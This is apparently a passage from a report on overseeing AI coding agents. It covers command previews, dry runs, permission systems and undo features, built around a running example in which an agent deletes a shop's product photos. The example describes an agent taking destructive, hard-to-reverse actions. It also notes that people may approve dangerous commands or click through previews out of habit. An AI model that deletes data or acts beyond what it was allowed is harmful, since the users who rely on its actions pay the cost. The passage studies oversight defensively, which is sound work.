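This works like a diff of the whole disk and would also reveal a deletion buried in a script. It takes more time and storage, and a long list of harmless changes could hide the important one. It also can't safely show everything. If the script sends emails, running it on a copy would send real ones unless the tool blocked the connection. Blocking the connection might change how the script behaves.

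An ordinary code diff would probably be empty, because the photos are outside the project and developers usually exclude build files from version control.

Only the first of these displays resembles one that people have used in a test with dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers saw the text of a command, and most of them approved it. Yan's participants saw actions described without technical commands, which is closer to a preview, but the experiment didn't compare these descriptions with command text. Neither experiment tested a computed preview or a before-and-after view.

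Other researchers recommend such displays but have not measured how many faults the displays reveal. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes previewing the plan, doing trial runs that change nothing, and carrying out risky work in stages. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

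A preview will probably help with the photos, because it puts the information next to the decision, as the principles for ordering code changes recommend, and does work that the developer would otherwise do from memory. But a test should include harmless deletions, since the word "OUTSIDE" in capitals might lead people to refuse those too. People might also learn to click through a preview that appeared 50 times a day.

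### Undoing an agent's actions

A wrong approval would matter much less if the tool moved the photos to a recycle bin instead of erasing them. Developers seem to value being able to undo an agent's actions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, respondents wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible in more than half of the responses. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relies on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes.

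VibeTrace lets the user return to an earlier step, give a new instruction and have the agent continue from there on a separate branch. One participant did this after the agent built a web page in a style he disliked. He kept the earlier discussion about the page's features and asked the agent to settle the design with him before building it again. This takes less work than starting over, but someone still has to find the step where things went wrong.

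Undo gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake easier to spot. The developer might discover the missing photos within minutes, when the shop's pages show empty frames, or only after the recycle bin has emptied automatically. A silent error in a customer's bill could go unnoticed for much longer.

Restoring the files also doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime, a limit that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls "external impact". Customers who saw empty frames may have bought elsewhere. If the agent had published the photos instead of deleting them, taking them down wouldn't remove copies other people had already saved. For actions like these, someone has to catch the mistake before the agent acts.
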